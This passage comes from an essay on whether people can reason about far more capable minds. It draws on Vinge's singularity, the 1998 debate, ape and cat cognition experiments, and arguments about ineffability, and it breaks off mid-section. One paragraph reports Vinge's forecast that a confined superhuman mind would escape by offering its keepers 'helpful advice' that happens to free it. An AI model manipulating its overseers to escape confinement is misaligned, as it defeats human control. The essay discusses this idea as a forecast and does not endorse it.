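# Reasoning about minds far more capable than our own

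## The question and where it came from

Philosophy and the study of artificial intelligence share the problem of how to reason about minds far more capable than one's own. The question is what people can say or predict about such a mind when they could not follow its thinking. Such a mind is usually called a superintelligence, meaning one that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains of interest. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the word a little more loosely in *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on an earlier article of his, to mean intelligence far above human levels. Theologians argued over a similar question about God long before anyone thought of building a mind.

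A cat lying on the desk while its owner fills in a tax return illustrates the difficulty. The cat sees the paper and the moving pen, and it may have learned that its owner, once at the desk, stays there for an hour. It doesn't understand income, deadlines or a state that can fine people, and no explanation would change that. The owner, however, can say fairly precisely what the cat is missing.

The species-gap argument starts from comparisons in which humans are the more capable species. Cats, chimpanzees and humans differ in what they can comprehend, and people describe those differences and draw conclusions from them. People should therefore also be able to discuss and make forecasts about minds more capable than their own.

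The incomprehensibility objection is that nobody can meaningfully discuss something beyond comprehension. A cat's owner describes the gap between their minds from the more capable side, but we would be in the cat's position with a superintelligence.

### What "reasoning about a mind" can mean

People who hold the two positions will talk past each other until they separate the different things "reasoning about" can mean. Suppose a client hands a shoebox of receipts to an accountant who knows the tax code far better than he does. He can refer to her, which takes only a name or a description that fits no one else. He can describe her in general terms, as someone who works to rules, wants to keep her licence, and has limited time. He can predict some things about her work. He doesn't know which deductions she will claim, but he expects a lower bill than he would have managed himself. He can also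 check some of what she tells him by adding up a column or looking up a paragraph she cites, even if he would never have found that paragraph on his own.

To comprehend a mind is to understand how it works and why it acts as it does, well enough to follow its reasoning. The client would comprehend the accountant's work if he could go through the return line by line and see why each entry was there. He cannot, but he gets by for years on referring, describing, predicting and checking, which all require less than comprehension.

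So the incomprehensibility objection also needs the premise that where comprehension fails, the other four fail too. The accountant is a counterexample for a small gap, but the question remains open for a very large one. The species-gap argument is also incomplete, because people who describe the gaps between themselves and less capable species have not yet shown that they can forecast anything about a mind more capable than their own.

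"Far more capable" can also mean more than one thing. A mind may simply be faster, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called "weak superhumanity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay from which the modern dispute descends. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one week for the masters is about 19,000 years for the prisoner. Still, no single thought the prisoner has need be too hard for the masters to understand, and a master with a transcript and an enormous amount of time could read it all.

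A mind may also be broader than ours, knowing more and considering more at once than any person can. Someone could then understand each piece of its work without ever understanding the whole.

A mind may also be able to think thoughts that humans cannot think at all. Vinge used "strong superhumanity" for anything beyond a human-equivalent mind at a higher clock speed, and he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. His example was a dog's mind run at very high speed, which he plainly thought would not reach any human insight even after a thousand years of a dog's life. The incomprehensibility objection is strongest when applied to a mind that exceeds ours as ours exceeds a dog's, and rather weak when applied to one that is merely faster. It is disputed whether there are any thoughts that humans could not reach by some route, however slow.

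### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge came to the problem as a fiction writer. His first American sale, "Bookworm, Run!", was a story about amplified intelligence that appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966, as he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003. According to one anecdote, John W. Campbell, the magazine's editor, told him he could not write about a superhuman character because nobody could. The evidence for it here is thin. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Cant Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) qualifies the anecdote with "supposedly", and its author doubts that such characters are impossible to write. Science fiction has a long history of attempting them, and a dog that doesn't understand what a person reading a book is doing may still understand much about people in its own way.

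Whatever Campbell said, Vinge treated the problem as a practical obstacle. He liked to write about interstellar empires, but he told Blaschke that such empires now seemed to him the work of beings who would come after humans, which made it very hard to write about them realistically for human readers. One way around this was to include a great disaster that held back technology. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he divided the galaxy into zones, made superhuman intelligence impossible in some of them, and put his characters of roughly human intelligence there.

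Vernor Vinge began calling the obstacle a "singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. The word appeared in print in this sense in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a page of which Singularity Weblog reproduces. In a later Lightspeed interview, *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled telling the panel that what followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He explained this with a comparison he used for decades: if a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, someone could explain our world to him in a day or two, but no one could explain it to a goldfish.

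Twain and the goldfish are both ignorant of our world, but only Twain could understand it if someone explained it to him. Vinge claims that people facing a superhuman world would be in the goldfish's position. The word "singularity" implies a milder limit, because it leaves room for some knowledge. He borrowed it from black holes, out of which, as he put it, one can get only a few types of information.

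Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, gave the idea its lasting form. He predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. The essay's best-known phrase is about his fellow novelists. He wrote that they increasingly "felt an opaque wall across the future", because their most diligent extrapolations now soon reached the unknowable.

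It matters that novelists were the first to struggle with portraying a superhuman mind, because a novelist has to supply a character's motives, conversation and inner life, which requires understanding the character. Someone who cannot write a superhuman character's monologue might still be able to say a few true things about what the character would cause to happen.

Vinge's essay compares humans with animals throughout, but mostly to make points about speed and control. He was comparing speeds when he wrote that the coming regime would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads, and machines would run those simulations even faster. He was writing about control when he said that an ultraintelligent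 machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Only the sped-up dog and the goldfish in the interviews are directly about understanding. A reader can accept that a machine would outpace us and escape our control without accepting that we could know nothing about it.

Vinge himself made several forecasts in the same pages. He expected progress to speed up sharply. He also expected physical confinement to fail, because even a mind that was merely fast would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He thought that a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a society of parts, some of them very competent on their own. The confinement forecast is the easiest to reconcile with the wall, since it concerns a human-like mind that only runs faster. The remark about a society of parts is harder to reconcile,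 because it describes the kind of mind that the wall was supposed to hide.

### The discussion of 1998

Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) to have the idea properly examined. He complained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen people contributed, including Hanson himself. Those who did not included the statistician I. J. Good, whose "ultraintelligent machine" Vinge had quoted in 1993, and the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky. Vinge replied to each contributor, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. The discussion was the first long examination of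 the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom opposed the claim most plainly. Hanson thought that any mind capable of abstract thought could learn a great deal about other minds, and Bostrom thought that some features of a superhuman world were predictable. Anders Sandberg, whom both Hanson and the science writer Damien Broderick quoted, worried that saying "we cannot predict anything" stopped people from inquiring further. Broderick took Vinge to mean only that we could not confidently anticipate what would happen. Alexander Chislenko spoke of a "concept horizon" whose position depends on the observer. The physicist Michael Nielsen gave examples of goals that would stay out of reach.

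The novelist Gregory Benford was content to let a superhuman minority disappear from view and doubted that the rest of humanity would much notice. Max More doubted the speed of the transition, Peter McCluskey disliked the name, and Mitchell Porter wanted a systematic way to build scenarios. David Brin, another novelist, placed the idea in the long history of hopes for transcendence. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the event would be both good and nearly inevitable, and Damien Sullivan raised the question of the outer limits on what superhumans could do.

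The programmer Hal Finney took up the animal comparison in an email list post that opens the selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He granted that insects understand nothing of human society, but they probably understand nothing at all, so the comparison proves little unless it concerns something insects can do. They do have a working model of their surroundings. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches do well around people, so the model predicts people tolerably in its own crude terms. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict some aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming near to understanding the thoughts behind it. His argument separates prediction from comprehension, but it is less reassuring about how much can be predicted, since even a louse well adapted to human hair cannot anticipate shampoo.

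In his reply, Vinge noted that the most common doubt in earlier conversations had been whether anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, while these commentators most often doubted unknowability. He narrowed his claim to what he called the mild form, which he still thought very credible. It held that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said he had no "killer argument" for the strong form, only an intuition, which he still held.

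He also described a less strange kind of superhuman. Most of what goes on in a human head never reaches awareness, and people rely on the results without seeing how they came about. A superhuman might be built the same way, with an enormous unconscious organisation beneath a deciding part not much deeper than a person. To us it would seem like somebody with extraordinarily good intuition. People could then converse with it and understand a fair amount of what it said, though they would not know where its ideas came from, just as they do not know where their own come from.

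Vinge also allowed that humans might mistake a superhuman intelligence they had created for a force of nature. They could then talk about it without knowing it was a mind, so they would not even be referring to it in the sense that matters here. He appended a scenario he had written in 1996 as one possible "flavor of unknowability". It describes a worldwide system of billions of reasoning nodes whose identities merge and break apart as the work requires, and he based it on two familiar things, gene-swapping bacteria and business corporations. He acknowledged that the scenario was speculation. Its use as an illustration is limited because a world he could describe is standing in for an unknowable one.

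Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers who told others not to bother analysing what would come after the transition to superhumans. Vinge did not quite do so, but replied that he liked speculating about superhumans and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition were gradual.

This mostly satisfied Vinge's critic, Hanson. In *Singularity*, a post of 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word", and instead disputed how soon and how fast the change would come. On 16 September Vinge restated his two points and added that they left the form of the posthuman world entirely unspecified. In the exchange that Finney and colleagues preserve, Hanson gave up seeking a more precise definition and said that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would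 come with superhumans.

Vinge went on using the strong wording. In 2003 he told Blaschke that the world after the event was "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. In the interview with Lightspeed he added a qualification, which he credited to a friend in robotics, that the world would be unintelligible to people as they are now but not to anyone whose own intelligence was rising along with it. On that reading, whether something is unknowable depends on how two minds compare at a given time, so the same world could be opaque to one observer and plain to another. David Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reproduces a 2008 conversation in which Vinge placed himself more firmly than most people among those who think that one cannot see past the event. He still argued from the comparison with other animals, saying that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing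 that afternoon.

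## What the gaps between cats, chimpanzees and humans show

Vinge compared people with goldfish to argue that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman minds. The species-gap argument starts from the same kind of comparison and comes to the opposite conclusion:

1. A cat cannot grasp much of what a chimpanzee does, and a chimpanzee cannot grasp much of what a human does.
2. People can describe these gaps and forecast some of their effects.
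3. Nothing marks humans as the top of the series.
4. So people can describe minds above their own and forecast some of what those minds will do.

Cats and chimpanzees seldom meet, and there is little research on how either sees the other. But chimpanzees do live alongside leopards, and *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses that case to test the series. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than leopards, yet leopards quite often kill them, and chimpanzees have nothing like the dominance over leopards that humans have over chimpanzees. The post is about power and its author claims no expertise, but it gives a reason not to assume that the gaps between the three species are equal.

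Psychologists have located part of the gap between chimpanzees and humans fairly precisely. Children pass the classic test of false belief at about four years old. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) describes the test as a puppet play in which the child has to predict what a mistaken puppet will do next. Apes had failed several tests that required them to use the same understanding to choose food. So the second premise, that people can describe the gaps, seems true. People can also forecast some effects. A vet knows that a cat that has been taken to the surgery once in a carrier will probably hide when it sees the carrier again. But in both examples the more capable species makes the description or forecast, and the forecast is about the less capable one.

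The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) disputes the third premise in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He asked why people assume that the limit of intelligence is as far above them as they are above an ant, when it might be at the human level or just beyond. He argued that everything physical known to science is finite, so reason presumably is too. Even if it is, its limit could be far above the human level. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, list some human weaknesses that suggest there is room for improvement: a very small working memory, slow reading and arithmetic, an inability to think hard about two things at once, and rapid loss of skills and facts. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit for all possible minds were the same as the limit these weaknesses set for humans. Still, a mind without them might only think our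 kinds of thoughts faster and in greater numbers, and some people hold that language and abstraction have already taken humans past the last gap in comprehension.

Someone can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because we would be less capable than the superintelligence we were trying to understand. The closest comparison is with what a chimpanzee can say about us. No chimpanzee has ever described how humans outclass it, so the series, taken literally, supports Vinge.

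The argument also depends on the premise that the weaker party in such a pair can know something worthwhile about the stronger one. Hal Finney defended this premise by reasoning about butterflies and lice, without experiments. Experimenters have since gathered better evidence for it.

### What the weaker party knows

A cat may well keep track of where its owner is, though it cannot understand what its owner does for a living. Takagi, Chijiiwa and colleagues (2021), in *Socio-spatial cognition in cats*, tested this on 50 cats, 27 from Japanese cat cafés and the rest from ordinary homes. They left each cat alone in a familiar room and played its owner's voice calling its name five times from a loudspeaker outside the door. After two and a half seconds, they played one more call, in either the owner's voice or a stranger's. This call came either from the same loudspeaker or from another inside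 the room, at least four metres away, which was too far for a person to have moved in that time.

Eight raters then watched the videos, with a neutral tone in place of the voices, and scored each cat's surprise from 0 to 4. They gave the highest scores to cats whose owner seemed to have jumped from one place to the other. A strange voice from a new place did not surprise the cats most, as it should have if they had only been reacting to novelty. The effect disappeared when Takagi and colleagues used the meows of familiar cats or sounds that were not voices. This evidence rests on human judgements of what a surprised cat looks like. A more mechanical measure, the time a cat took to turn towards the inside loudspeaker, depended on where the sound came from but showed no effect of whose voice it was.

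Familiarity seems to help cats learn names. *Cats learn the names of their friend cats in their daily lives* reports that house cats looked longer at a screen when they heard a companion cat's name and then saw a different cat's face, but café cats did not. When the experiment used people's names and faces, the cats that had lived longest with their families looked longest at the mismatches.

Wild animals can correctly judge people to be more dangerous than lions without knowing what makes people so dangerous. Liana Zanette and colleagues (2023), in *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna*, hid loudspeakers and cameras at waterholes in the Greater Kruger area and recorded how animals reacted to various sounds. Animals of many species fled more readily from people talking in ordinary voices than from the sounds of lions.

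Predicting a particular act takes much more than knowing that someone is near or dangerous. The best evidence that an animal can do it comes from great apes. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues showed short videos to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and recorded their gaze with an infrared eye-tracker. The videos showed a quarrel between a man and a person in an ape costume, whom the experimenters called King Kong. In two opening clips, Kong hid in one of two haystacks while the man watched, and the man went to the correct one. In the test clip, the man again saw Kong hide, but Kong ran off while the man was away. The man then came back and walked up the middle, giving no hint of which haystack he would try.

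The apes knew that both haystacks were empty. An ape that expected the man to act on the facts had no reason to look at either, but one that expected him to act on his mistaken belief should have looked at the haystack where he last saw Kong. Kong switched haystacks while the man was still there in half of the versions and after he had gone in the other half, so an ape could not succeed by always looking at the first hiding place or always at the last. A second experiment used the same design with a stolen stone and two boxes.

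Of 40 apes in the haystack experiment, 30 looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached, and 20 of those looked first at the one he would wrongly choose. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about one time in ten, which is too often for psychologists to normally count it as a finding. The result was clearer in the experiment with boxes, where 22 of 30 apes looked at a box and 17 of those looked first at the correct one. That would happen by chance less than one time in fifty. For the 29 apes that took part in both experiments, the combined result would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) reports that apes as a group also passed a quite different test, based on helping.

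Bonobos can also act on what a person has or hasn't seen. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, seated a bonobo across a table from an experimenter, with three upturned cups between them. A second experimenter hid food under one cup in full view of the bonobo. On some trials a solid barrier blocked the first experimenter's view, and on others the barrier had a window. The first experimenter then waited ten seconds, looked over the cups and wondered aloud where the food was. The bonobo got the food only if he found it. Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind, and the odds of its pointing to the cup were more than three times as high when the barrier was solid. The bonobos also pointed sooner when the man had not seen the food being hidden, and they mostly pointed to the right cup.

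Only three bonobos took part, all male. Catherine Crockford of the French research organisation CNRS called the work a valuable contribution and summarised the result as "at least two of three" (Michigan Public, 2025). One of the bonobos, Kanzi, spent his whole life in research facilities among human scientists and may not be typical of the species (National Geographic, *Can bonobos use their imagination?*).

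### Whether the apes understand what they predict

Critics have proposed simpler explanations for all of this. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes offered the most sceptical one for the 2016 experiments. She calls it "submentalizing", which means predicting behaviour through general processes of attention and memory that aren't specialised for thinking about minds. In the videos with the boxes, the man wore a bright green shirt. On her account, an ape might have remembered the shirt together with the box that held the stone when the shirt was last on screen. Seeing the shirt again would then have reminded the ape of that box and led it to look there.

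Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Submentalizing Cannot Explain Belief-Based Action Anticipation in Apes*, answered Heyes with a version of the video that replaced the characters with inanimate shapes. The apes paid as much attention as before, but they made far fewer anticipatory looks and showed no significant preference for the right box. This is limited evidence against Heyes, because fewer looks also make a preference harder to detect. An older result they cite is clearer. Apes who had watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two objects expected it to reach for the same object after the two changed places. When a mechanical claw made the same movements, apes looked at both objects equally.

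Another explanation is that the apes predict what the man will do without thinking about his beliefs. They may instead use a rule that agents search for things where they last saw them. Krupenye and colleagues raised this possibility themselves and admitted that it applies in principle to every test in which an object changes place. Bugnyar, who was not involved in the work, thought their case against such a rule should count as a working hypothesis until someone tested it.

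Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) tried to do this in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*. They showed 47 apes a new barrier covered in white fabric. The fabric was opaque for 23 of them and a mesh that the other 24 could see through from close by. From a distance the two barriers looked the same. All the apes then watched the same video, in which the man went behind the barrier while Kong moved the object and took it away. Because the video was the same, the man's behaviour could not explain any difference between the groups. Only an ape that remembered being unable to see through the barrier had reason to expect him to search in the old place.

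The outcome was mixed. First looks, the basis of the 2016 result, did not differ between the groups, and in the opaque group they split seven to six. The other measure compared total looking times as (T − D)/(T + D), where T is the time an ape spent looking at the box where the man would wrongly search and D is the time it spent looking at the other box. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the ape looked only at the first box. Thirty apes had a score. The opaque group scored above chance and the see-through group did not, and a difference that large between them would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. This is some evidence that apes use their own experience to work out what a person can see, but it would be more convincing if both measures had agreed.

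Townrow and Krupenye have faced similar objections. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, pointed out that the bonobos had learned in the practice trials that a man who saw the food hidden would hand it over without any pointing. The trials with the window were nearly the same as practice. In the trials with the solid barrier, a bonobo that did nothing got the food only when the man guessed right, about one time in three, so reward alone could have taught it to point. Townrow and Krupenye had looked for signs of learning across the trials and found none, but the bonobos may have learned from people before the experiment began. Tauzin also cites work by his own group, with larger samples and no practice, in which human infants used pointing to give an ignorant partner better information and apes did not.

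Royka and Santos (2025) raise an objection that bears more directly on forecasting in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*. They ask the reader to imagine being chained up in a dungeon, with the key lying outside the window. When a stranger walks past, the prisoner will bang on the window and point at the key despite having no idea what the stranger knows. The bonobos could also have pointed without any view of what the man knew. To rule this out, they want experiments in which an animal has to expect something specific of an ignorant person. For example, it might show surprise when someone who could not know where an object is hidden picks the right place out of fifty on the first try.

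These explanations differ in how much they weaken the species-gap argument. If Heyes is right about the green shirt, the apes weren't predicting the man's behaviour, so the experiment provides no evidence about what a less capable mind can know about a more capable one. If the apes follow a rule about where agents search, they did predict his behaviour without understanding him, which is the kind of knowledge the argument needs. In Royka and Santos's version, the bonobo can't predict what the man will do next but can still influence him to its own advantage, as a client may get good work from an accountant whose methods he could never predict.

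It matters which explanation is true when the situation changes. A rule about last-seen places works until the man has a map, a telephone or a friend who watched from the window. An observer who understands that the man acts on beliefs, and that beliefs have many sources, can allow for these. An animal with only the rule will keep making confident but wrong predictions, with no warning that the rule no longer applies.

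### The needle, the rifle and the land registry

Experiments and ordinary observation show that animals know a fair amount about people, although there are other things about us they cannot understand. They know when people are present and whether to run. They learn when somebody will feed them and which door that person will use, and an ape can work out which box a person with a mistaken belief will open.

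A cat that has been vaccinated before can anticipate the carrier, the car and the needle. It cannot know that the vaccine will protect it from a disease it might be exposed to next year, and everything it can perceive suggests that its owner has turned on it. The cat predicts the events correctly but is wrong about whether they are good for it.

An antelope makes a different kind of mistake with a rifle. It knows that people are dangerous, especially close up, so it keeps its distance. But a distance that would be safe with a lion is much too short with a rifle. The antelope is right to keep away but underestimates how far away it needs to be, and antelopes that survive a near miss may learn to stay farther away.

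Animals cannot understand land law. When a company buys a forest to clear it for a plantation, the chimpanzees living there cannot see, hear or smell any difference on the day of the signing. Their first sign of the sale is the machinery, which may arrive years later, and no amount of watching people would have helped them.

Animals can predict the results of human reasoning that they can't understand. A cat waits by the door at ten to six every weekday because its owner comes home at six. The owner's return depends on an employment contract and a railway timetable, which are as far beyond the cat as land law is beyond the chimpanzee. The cat's success depends less on how simple the human reasoning is than on whether the result recurs, some sign precedes it, and the outcome is of a kind that already means something to a cat. The sale of the forest gives no sign beforehand. The benefit of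 the vaccine is an illness that doesn't happen, which the cat has no way of connecting with the needle. The rifle shot has an obvious effect, but it usually kills the animal before it can learn from it.

This way of drawing the line helps the species-gap argument in one respect, because the weaker party can succeed without following the stronger party's reasoning. It hurts the argument in another, because most of what animals know about people comes from long exposure, over their own lives or their ancestors'. On islands where nobody had ever lived, animals often let the first sailors walk up to them with clubs. People trying to forecast the behaviour of the first superintelligence would be more like those island animals than like the savanna herds that have lived beside hunters since before modern humans existed.

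A less capable mind's knowledge of a more capable one isn't wholly tied to familiar scenes, however. Krupenye and colleagues chose haystacks and a man in an ape suit because their apes could never have met anything like them, and the apes' expectations carried over. But these apes had spent years around people, and the man in the video wanted something apes also want, to find an object that somebody had hidden. The experiment gives no reason to think they could have predicted him if he had been pursuing a goal apes don't share, such as doing his accounts.

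### No single ladder

Critics deny that cats, chimpanzees and humans can be placed on a single scale of intelligence, as this section has done so far. Kelly challenged his readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale. He argued that nobody can, because intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking and each species has its own combination of them. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways.

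Chilson and Schwitzgebel take general intelligence to be the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. Any single score has to weight those many goals and environments somehow. One set of weights might give a mind a score of 3.56, while another, equally reasonable set would give a very different score. Using human strengths as the standard doesn't solve the problem, since it leaves out abilities humans lack, such as sensing electric fields in water or hovering in mid-air. A standard based on dolphins' strengths could give humans a low score because they cope so badly in the sea.

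Suppose we score two minds on *n* abilities, as (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) and (*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ), and calculate each mind's overall score as a weighted sum such as *w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ. If each mind is better at something, some positive weights rank the first mind higher and others rank the second higher. One mind ranks higher under every choice of positive weights only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Humans don't meet that condition even against cats, because cats can hear sounds up to 79 kilohertz, as Takagi and colleagues note, which is far above the human limit.

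Closely related species don't fall into a simple ranking either. *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan* reviews earlier research in which bonobos did better than chimpanzees on tasks about other minds, while chimpanzees did better on tasks about tools and physical causes. These results may reflect differences in attention and interest more than differences in ability.

The chimpanzee Ayumu became the best-known case of an animal beating humans at a mental task. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported a test in which numerals appeared at scattered places on a touchscreen and were then covered by blank squares. Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals were shown only very briefly, he did better than university students. Chimpanzees seemed to have an ability that humans had lost or never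 had.

The comparison was unfair because Ayumu had practised for far longer than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) gave humans extended practice on a similar task and found that they could match him. Ayumu's performance was still remarkable, but one well-trained animal doesn't show that chimpanzees in general remember better than humans. People still repeat this claim. One commenter under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, summarising a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, lists working memory among the things chimpanzees sometimes do better than people. Kelly's argument against the ladder doesn't depend on Ayumu, since the squirrel example would support it equally well.

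The criticism of the ladder weakens the idea of a superintelligence less than Kelly supposed. A superintelligence is by definition better than humans at nearly everything, so most reasonable weightings of abilities will rank it above them. Kelly thought that no single entity could be better at so much, because engineers have to trade one strength for another. But those trade-offs apply among designs with the same resources. A modern laptop is faster than a 1985 computer, stores more and weighs less. There is no obvious reason why a mind with far more resources than a human brain would have to be worse at anything important.

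Chilson and Schwitzgebel more modestly expect artificial intelligence to be "strange intelligence", far better than humans at some things and worse at others, with occasional mistakes that few people would make. If they are right, anyone who ranks such a system above humans and reasons from that ranking will repeatedly overestimate some of its abilities and underestimate others.

### One ability at a time

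Defenders of the species-gap argument can keep it without ranking all minds on a single scale if they restate it for individual abilities. Suppose a mind, S, far surpasses another mind, W, in some ability.

1. W cannot do what S does with this ability, and may not be able to follow how S does it.
2. W can observe some of the results, and either has seen enough of them or knows enough about what S is after to expect more of the same kind.
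3. So W can forecast results of that kind.

S need not be the more intelligent of the two overall, so the argument can now draw on cases in which humans are the weaker party. Nobody can remember where a squirrel has put thousands of acorns, but anyone who has watched squirrels can predict that it will come back in winter and dig many of them up. A person sitting beside a cat can correctly expect it to turn its head towards a mouse whose squeak is too high for humans to hear. Zoologists have worked out in great detail how bats find insects by echo, though they can't do it themselves. In each case people reason about an ability superior to their own, and observation confirms their conclusions.

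The restated argument also allows the answer to differ from one ability to another. It works well for memory, where the result is easy to see, but badly for whatever produced the land sale, because chimpanzees can't observe anything relevant until it is too late. Whether we could forecast a superintelligence would then depend on what we were trying to forecast. Even a cat can forecast some things about its owner, such as when the owner will be home.

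Still, when humans lack an ability that another animal has, they can use their other abilities to make up for it, an advantage that cats don't have. A zoologist who can't echolocate can build a microphone that picks up the bat's calls, slow the recording down, and reason about it using physics. Lacking echolocation doesn't impair the zoologist's understanding, and the bat surpasses us only in an ability that we can study and understand.

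That recourse might fail against a mind whose understanding surpassed ours. The chimpanzee in the forest doesn't know about the sale and has no concept of a sale, so it cannot even wonder whether one has happened. Humans might likewise lack the concepts needed to understand some of what a superintelligence does, in which case they could not even say what they had failed to forecast.

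## Whether something beyond comprehension can be discussed

Unlike chimpanzees, people can at least wonder what they might be missing. Defenders of the incomprehensibility objection reply that someone who says "a far more capable mind might do something we could never understand" isn't thinking about anything.

They can argue for this on logical grounds, since anyone who claims that nobody can say anything about a thing has just said something about it. They can also argue that words convey nothing if neither the speaker nor the listener has any grasp of what they stand for. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, gives a more technical argument, which implies that we could have no grounds for counting something as thought or language if we could not interpret it.

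### Saying that nobody can say anything

Philosophers of religion know the logical argument well, because mystics have often described God as ineffable, or impossible to express in any language humans could use. *Ineffability* (William Alston, 1956) presents a conversation about it between Philologos, who distrusts such statements, and Mysticus, who defends them. Mysticus relies on W. T. Stace, who had written that no concepts apply to God and that any statement of the form "God is x" is false. Philologos points out that "God is ineffable" has that form, and he compares Stace to a man who says in English that he can't speak English.

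The claim that no predicate in a class *C* applies to a thing *x* cannot be true if *C* contains every predicate. The phrase "is a thing to which no predicate in *C* applies" is itself a predicate, which we can call *I*. If the claim were true, *I* would apply to *x*. But *C* contains *I*, so a predicate in *C* would apply to *x* after all. If *C* leaves out *I*, no contradiction follows.

Alston adds that the speaker must be able to say which thing the sentence is about without using a predicate from *C*. Otherwise the speaker relies on a description he has just ruled out.

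Mysticus tries to keep the unrestricted claim. He says that "ineffable" only denies something of God, that religious descriptions are metaphors, and that calling God "the object of worship" tells us nothing about what God is like. Philologos thinks that whatever Mysticus has to admit about God, he will say it isn't really a predicate. If so, Mysticus is showing how he uses the word "predicate" and is no longer making a claim about God.

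Stace also argued that the intellect cannot grasp mystical experience, because the intellect works by separating and analysing while the experience is an undivided unity. Philologos replies that this is like showing a documentary film to prove that photography is impossible, because Stace has to conceptualise the experience to prove that nobody can. Using Vinge's scenario of minds that merge and break apart to prove that superhumans are wholly unknowable would be the same mistake.

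Philologos recommends that people who call God ineffable say exactly what they cannot do. They might be unable to describe him in positive and literal terms, to describe anything except his outward relations to other things, or to describe him as precisely as scientists describe nature. None of these claims contradicts itself. He suspects that people drop the qualification because dropping it does no harm with similar words. A baseball team can be unbeatable in its league, unbeatable by any amateur team, or simply unbeatable, and the last is wildly improbable but consistent. "Ineffable" looks like the same sort of word, but if God is ineffable without qualification, then nothing can be said about him, including that he is ineffable.

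*Embracing the Unknowable* (Piilola 2023) ranks kinds of ineffability by strength. In the weakest kind, a person can overcome the difficulty by learning a new language or concept. In stronger kinds, no concept available to the human mind is enough. In the strongest, no mind of any kind could conceive of the thing. Stace held this strongest view about God, writing that no mind could understand God's mystery. Hardly anyone would say this of a superintelligence, since another superintelligence could presumably understand it. The usual claim is that no human could follow a superintelligence's reasoning. A human can make this claim without contradiction because the claim is not part of that reasoning.

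Piilola wants to defend absolute ineffability and is dissatisfied with recent answers to the paradox, which either weaken the claim or divide God into a part that people can talk about and a part that they can't. A theologian who believes that God has no parts has good reason to dislike the second answer, but no similar reason applies to a machine. An engineer can state how much electricity a computer uses and which problems it has solved, while admitting that she has no idea how it solved them.

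Alston himself later moved some way towards the mystics. Piilola quotes his 2005 thesis that nothing we can think or say about God "is strictly true of God as he is in himself", though Alston was somewhat ambivalent about it. A critic, Bennett-Hunter, observed that Alston could ensure he was talking about God only by treating God as something people experience directly, an exception that made God less than wholly ineffable.

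People can also make the more cautious claim that there may be thoughts no human can have, without singling out any particular thing. *Beyond Us*, an essay on the limits of thought, compares this claim with Socrates saying that he knows nothing specific about the world outside his mind. Socrates would not contradict himself, because he would be talking about his own knowledge, and someone who makes the cautious claim is likewise talking about humans. The essay admits that even "something" and "exists" are human words that may not suit whatever lies past the limit, and it uses them only as placeholders. It adds that we understand the idea of such a limit from animals, which cannot represent some properties that we know are there. Alston also leaves room for a thing that nobody can talk about in any way, though he says that "we can only signalize the fact by leaving it unrecorded".

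### The proof that nobody has found

A sentence can be consistent and still mean nothing to the person saying it. For example, a child who has heard adults mention inflation can say "inflation is bad" without contradiction and without having any idea what inflation is. The objection from content is that everyone who talks about a superintelligence's plans is in the same position.

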